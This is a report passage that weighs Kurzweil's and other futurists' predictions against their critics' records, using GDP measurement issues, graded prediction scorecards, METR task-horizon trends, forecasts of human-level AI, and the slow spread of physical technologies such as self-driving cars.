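Economists' measure of real growth is roughly an average of how fast the quantity of each product grows, weighted by spending. Trammell shows that this measure works well if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way whether rich or poor, because more real consumption then always means that people are better off. But rich people spend a smaller share of their income on basic food than poor people do, so the condition fails.

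New products are a particular problem for measuring growth. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food until someone invents the string quartet, which was also Baumol's example. Suppose food output grows 10 percent a year and the number of concerts stays constant. If people end up spending half their money on concerts, measured growth falls from 10 to 5 percent, even though everyone is better off because they have as much food as before and music as well.

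The order of improvements can also affect measured growth. A 10 percent increase in the number of concerts adds one percentage point to growth if people spend a tenth of their money on concerts, but five points if they spend half. If cheaper food leads people to spend a larger share of their money on concerts, the same two improvements add more to growth when food gets cheaper first. Two countries could therefore end up with the same goods but have recorded different amounts of growth.

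Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide when comparing rich and poor countries today, or one country's living standards decades apart, but he objects to using it to compare possible futures with different technologies. He writes that, given two such futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one in which GDP had grown more slowly. He thinks robots that can build copies of themselves would make the problem worse.

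This weakens any argument that steady 2 percent growth means technology is changing life slowly. It also makes the forecasts for 2030 harder to interpret, because we could not tell from a 15 percent growth rate alone how much better people lived. MacAskill could lose his bet even if the world changed as much as he expected, because people might spend most of their money on things that machines could not make more of.

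## How have the forecasts of both sides turned out?

Kurzweil has by far the longest record to check, because he put dates on hundreds of predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and graders have now assessed the chapters on 2009 and 2019. The critics made fewer dated forecasts, but several said how far off they thought human-level AI was or which technologies would disappoint.

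### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books and graded them himself. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which put 86 percent in the top two categories. In another self-assessment, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted only 108 predictions in the same book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, together 94 percent.

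Stuart Armstrong, who had already studied predictions about AI with Sotala, looked for other graders. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to score each from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Nine people made 531 judgements. Under the rules in his companion post of the same name, graders allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but gave him no benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements. They did not mark statements down for being obvious. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly.

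In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 52 percent of the predictions plainly false and 12 percent plainly true.

| Year predicted | Graded by | Statements | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
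| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86 percent | 2 percent |
| 2009 | nine volunteers | 172 | 42 percent | 46 percent |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30 percent | 57 percent |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24 percent | 67 percent |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment of his predictions and the others' comes from how generously he read his own words. He counted his prediction that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewelry as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. In judging his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, he counted cameras and music players as computers. If a device arrived a few years late, he often called the prediction essentially correct, on the grounds that he had meant decades, not exact years.

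The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. This counts as two statements under Armstrong's method, and one of his graders marked the first false and the second true. A grader who treated it as a single prediction would mark it false.

None of these percentages measures skill, because nobody knows how an ordinary well-informed person would have scored in 1999. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was far better than chance, since most of the statements were quite specific. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several other futurists under different rules, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3 percent.

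Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate over 20 years than over ten. Some readers suggested that he was right but about a decade early, and others that change takes twice as long as he expects. These corrections would move his 1999 forecast of human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 or 2059, respectively. But applying one correction to all his predictions is risky because they failed unevenly.

### Did he do better on computing?

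Kurzweil grouped his predictions for 2009 under subject headings such as education, warfare and health. Most of these headings describe where people use a technology, not whether it depends mainly on computing, so this report uses its own division by type of technology. It covers nine predictions whose outcomes are fairly clear from the gradings, readers' comments or public statistics.

| Prediction | Year | Field | Outcome |
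|---|---|---|---|
| Databases record almost everything people do, despite strong encryption | 2019 | software | true |
| Neural networks are in wide use | 2019 | software | true |
| Phones translate speech between languages | 2009 | software | true, but years late |
| Carbon nanotube circuits are common | 2019 | chip materials | false |
| Callers appear in three dimensions and can pass for someone in the room | 2019 | displays | false |
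| Fully convincing simulated touch is widely available | 2019 | devices worn on the body | false |
| Intelligent roads carry long-distance traffic | 2009 | transport | false |
| Prices fall outside the computer industry | 2009 | whole economy | false |
| Life expectancy exceeds 100 years | 2019 | medicine | false |

The last three rows support the critics. Alex Knapp reviewed the predictions for 2009 in *Forbes* and found most of them wrong, and *The New Atlantis* singled out the forecast about prices from his review. Kurzweil had expected cheaper computing to make almost everything else cheaper too, but American consumer prices rose by 29 percent between 1999 and 2009. American life expectancy was 78.8 years in 2019.

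Dividing software from things that have to act on the body or the physical world fits the forecasts better than dividing computing from everything else, because the middle three rows concern electronic devices. Armstrong's 34 graders agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of them false and all about simulated presence or touch. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* similarly thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software.

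Nine items with clear outcomes are not a fair sample, and the 2009 chapter could not have provided a much fairer one. In Kurzweil's self-assessment, health and medicine take up about a tenth of the pages on 2009, and no heading covers farming, energy, transport or construction. His high score for that year is therefore weak evidence about the fields that the critics call slow.

Kurzweil also wrote in that document that his law "does not apply to non-information technologies", citing razors, which went from one blade to two to four without anyone expecting eight. This exception matches the critics' view of the present, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2001 claim that the law holds for all technology. It also makes the law difficult to test, because if drug development stays slow, he can reply that it has not yet become an information technology.

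### AI in late 2026

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030. Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, according to Mediafax. The 2029 and 2030 dates are only a few years away.

In 2002 Kurzweil put a version of his forecast into a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Each staked $10,000, with Kurzweil betting that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. In the test, three judges interview a machine and three people by text, spending two hours with each, and try to pick out the machine. In a 2025 study at the University of California, San Diego, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but they chatted for only five minutes. A machine that can pass for a person over two hours might still be unable to do a person's job, so researchers now use other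 measures.

METR compares AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve to each system's results, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls with length, and *h* is the "time horizon", the length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a 40-hour horizon is far from reliable on a week's work. If *b* is 1, it succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to ten hours.

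The length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, is rising very quickly. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

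But METR's tasks come from programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, and most have answers that a computer can check. METR has now added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

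The trend is less precise than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which widened the gap between GPT-5 and the two GPT-4 versions by one to two doublings.

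Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. About five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The two measures agree well, but both rely on tests with checkable answers, so they could fail to measure the same things.

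The index also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that ten points at the top of an AI index represent the same improvement as ten at the bottom. We therefore can't tell from a steady rise in the index whether intelligence itself is growing exponentially, linearly or in some other way.

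ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning. It puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions and 99.9 percent with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. This is strong evidence against the view that AI could not learn a new task quickly. But the environments are small, and an AI can try moves in them without the delays and costs of laboratory experiments.

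### Success on real research

AI companies now publish figures on how well AI does their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates suggest that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of two to three hours, whereas on METR's tests GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks of about 40 hours.

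Success also varies greatly by task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Many of the researchers said people had still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. The company warns that staff may have given AI different tasks as it improved. If they gave it harder work each month, the figures understate the progress.

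Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the length of real tasks that AI can complete with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam finds, AI can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap arises partly because METR measures task length by the time generally skilled programmers take, and someone who already knows the project might be ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which Naam thinks is growing.

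The strongest recent evidence on the other side is METR's November report on Anthropic, which Patel also cites. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement. It also says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

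By late 2026, no AI could do everything any person can do, which is Kurzweil's definition of human-level AI. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, says the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but complains that it often fails to understand what the user wanted.

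Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is still possible. If the length of task that AI can complete with 80 percent success doubled every 3.6 months from Naam's figure of 16 minutes, it would reach a week's work by the end of 2028 and a year's work in the second half of 2030. But AI has improved more slowly than that on OpenAI's set of real tasks, and human-level AI would also have to master judgement and physical work.

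### Current forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI can do everything any person can | 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | one system passes a Turing test, does well on language and school mathematics tests, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
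| Metaculus, "general AI" | one system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | 2047 |

The dates from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, in April and May. Its dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80 percent likely. Without that condition, the date by which the experts thought such AI more likely than not to arrive would be somewhat later than 2050.

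Different definitions alone cannot explain the gap. The Metaculus question requires a robot to assemble a model car, which the institute's definition does not, yet the Metaculus date is 18 years earlier. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Most forecasts have moved earlier since 2020, when Metaculus forecasters typically expected general AI in about 50 years. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in a larger survey a year later, the date was 2047. Kurzweil has not changed his date, so other forecasts are now much closer to his.

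The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI match the best programmers in early 2027 and far exceed people at everything within about a year. By the end of 2025, the group expected fully automated programming only in the early 2030s. In April 2026 it moved its dates earlier, as the time horizons METR measures kept growing.

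Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that the acceleration of AI research is several months ahead of the original scenario. But Naam finds that the scenario overestimates the length of tasks AI can do in real research by more than a factor of 100. Both could be right if AI speeds researchers up by doing many short tasks well.

### The critics' record on computing and AI

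People who predicted an early end to growth in computing were mostly wrong. Kaku said in 2012 that Moore's law would collapse in about ten years. But transistor counts doubled about every two years between the Pentium 4, which had 42 million in 2000, and Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024 with 208 billion. The B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, and the doubling time is 2.1 years if only one is counted.

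Few of Kurzweil's main critics made this mistake. Lanier and Quiggin took Moore's law seriously, and Tuomi's complaint that people exaggerated its pace has held up well.

The critics did worse on AI. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", and he doubted that a singularity would come before 2300. He based this partly on his own work in AI, which had taught him a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

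In reply to the 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance of how to build an AI as knowledge that it would take a long time. He said that aircraft and nuclear power had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were only five years away. This was the better argument. But in the same reply he dismissed Moore's law as a guide to when AI would arrive, although the rapid progress that followed depended heavily on more computing power.

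Older critics had a similarly mixed record. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus alongside Kurzweil. In 1965 Dreyfus complained that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 he lost a game to a chess program. He was right, however, that the methods of the time would handle ambiguity and context poorly, and those problems held the field back for decades.

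Other sceptical claims cannot be judged yet. Allen and Greaves argued only that the singularity would not arrive by 2045, and Hanson estimated that the switch to faster economic growth would come in about 2150.

### Self-driving cars and Smil's other examples

In his 2015 article for IEEE Spectrum, Smil gave five examples of hopes he considered inflated. More than a decade later, two of them have partly come true.

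| Hope that Smil listed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-driving electric cars | taxis without drivers operate in several American cities |
| Individually tailored cancer cures | treatments made from a patient's own immune cells have cured some people with blood cancers |
| Hypersonic airliners | no airline flies even supersonic passengers |
| Printed hearts and kidneys | nobody has received one |
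| A transition from fossil fuels to renewable energy | solar power grew from about 1 to 7 percent of world electricity between 2015 and 2024, but fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of all energy |

The optimists' forecasts failed first on self-driving cars. Kurzweil expected automated driving systems on nearly all roads by 2019. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Musk promised more than a million robotaxis by 2020.

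In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions that run to 2050, and he has graded them every year since, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day. In 2022, Cruise began charging for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco.

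Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week, many of them in electric cars, so Smil's example was no longer just a hope. Weekly rides had grown eightfold in 21 months, doubling every seven months. They were still far fewer than one in a thousand American car journeys, and each new city needs vehicles, depots and permission to operate. The software eventually worked, as singularitarians expected, but the service spread much more slowly than a new program does.

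### Life expectancy, nanobots and travel

Most forecasts for purely physical technologies have fallen behind schedule. Around 2009, Kurzweil said that within about 15 years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. This has not happened, and he now expects it between 2029 and 2035. Worldwide, life expectancy has risen by about three and a half months a year since 2000, largely because poorer countries have caught up. AI-designed drugs may raise it further, but they mostly treat single diseases.

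Kurzweil has also pushed back his forecast for nanobots that work inside the brain. Nobody has built one. In 2005 he expected them to scan the brain from the inside during the 2020s. According to Mediafax, he now expects them to play a major role in the 2030s, entering the brain through its capillaries, and to help multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Moravec was too optimistic about larger robots. In 1999 he expected human-sized robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard to be able to dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners became common, but they do one job, and even the latest humanoid robots work mainly in factories and trials.

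Smil's observation that travel between continents has hardly become faster since 1958 also still holds. The American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, more than 77 years after a pilot first did so, but its airliner has not yet carried passengers.
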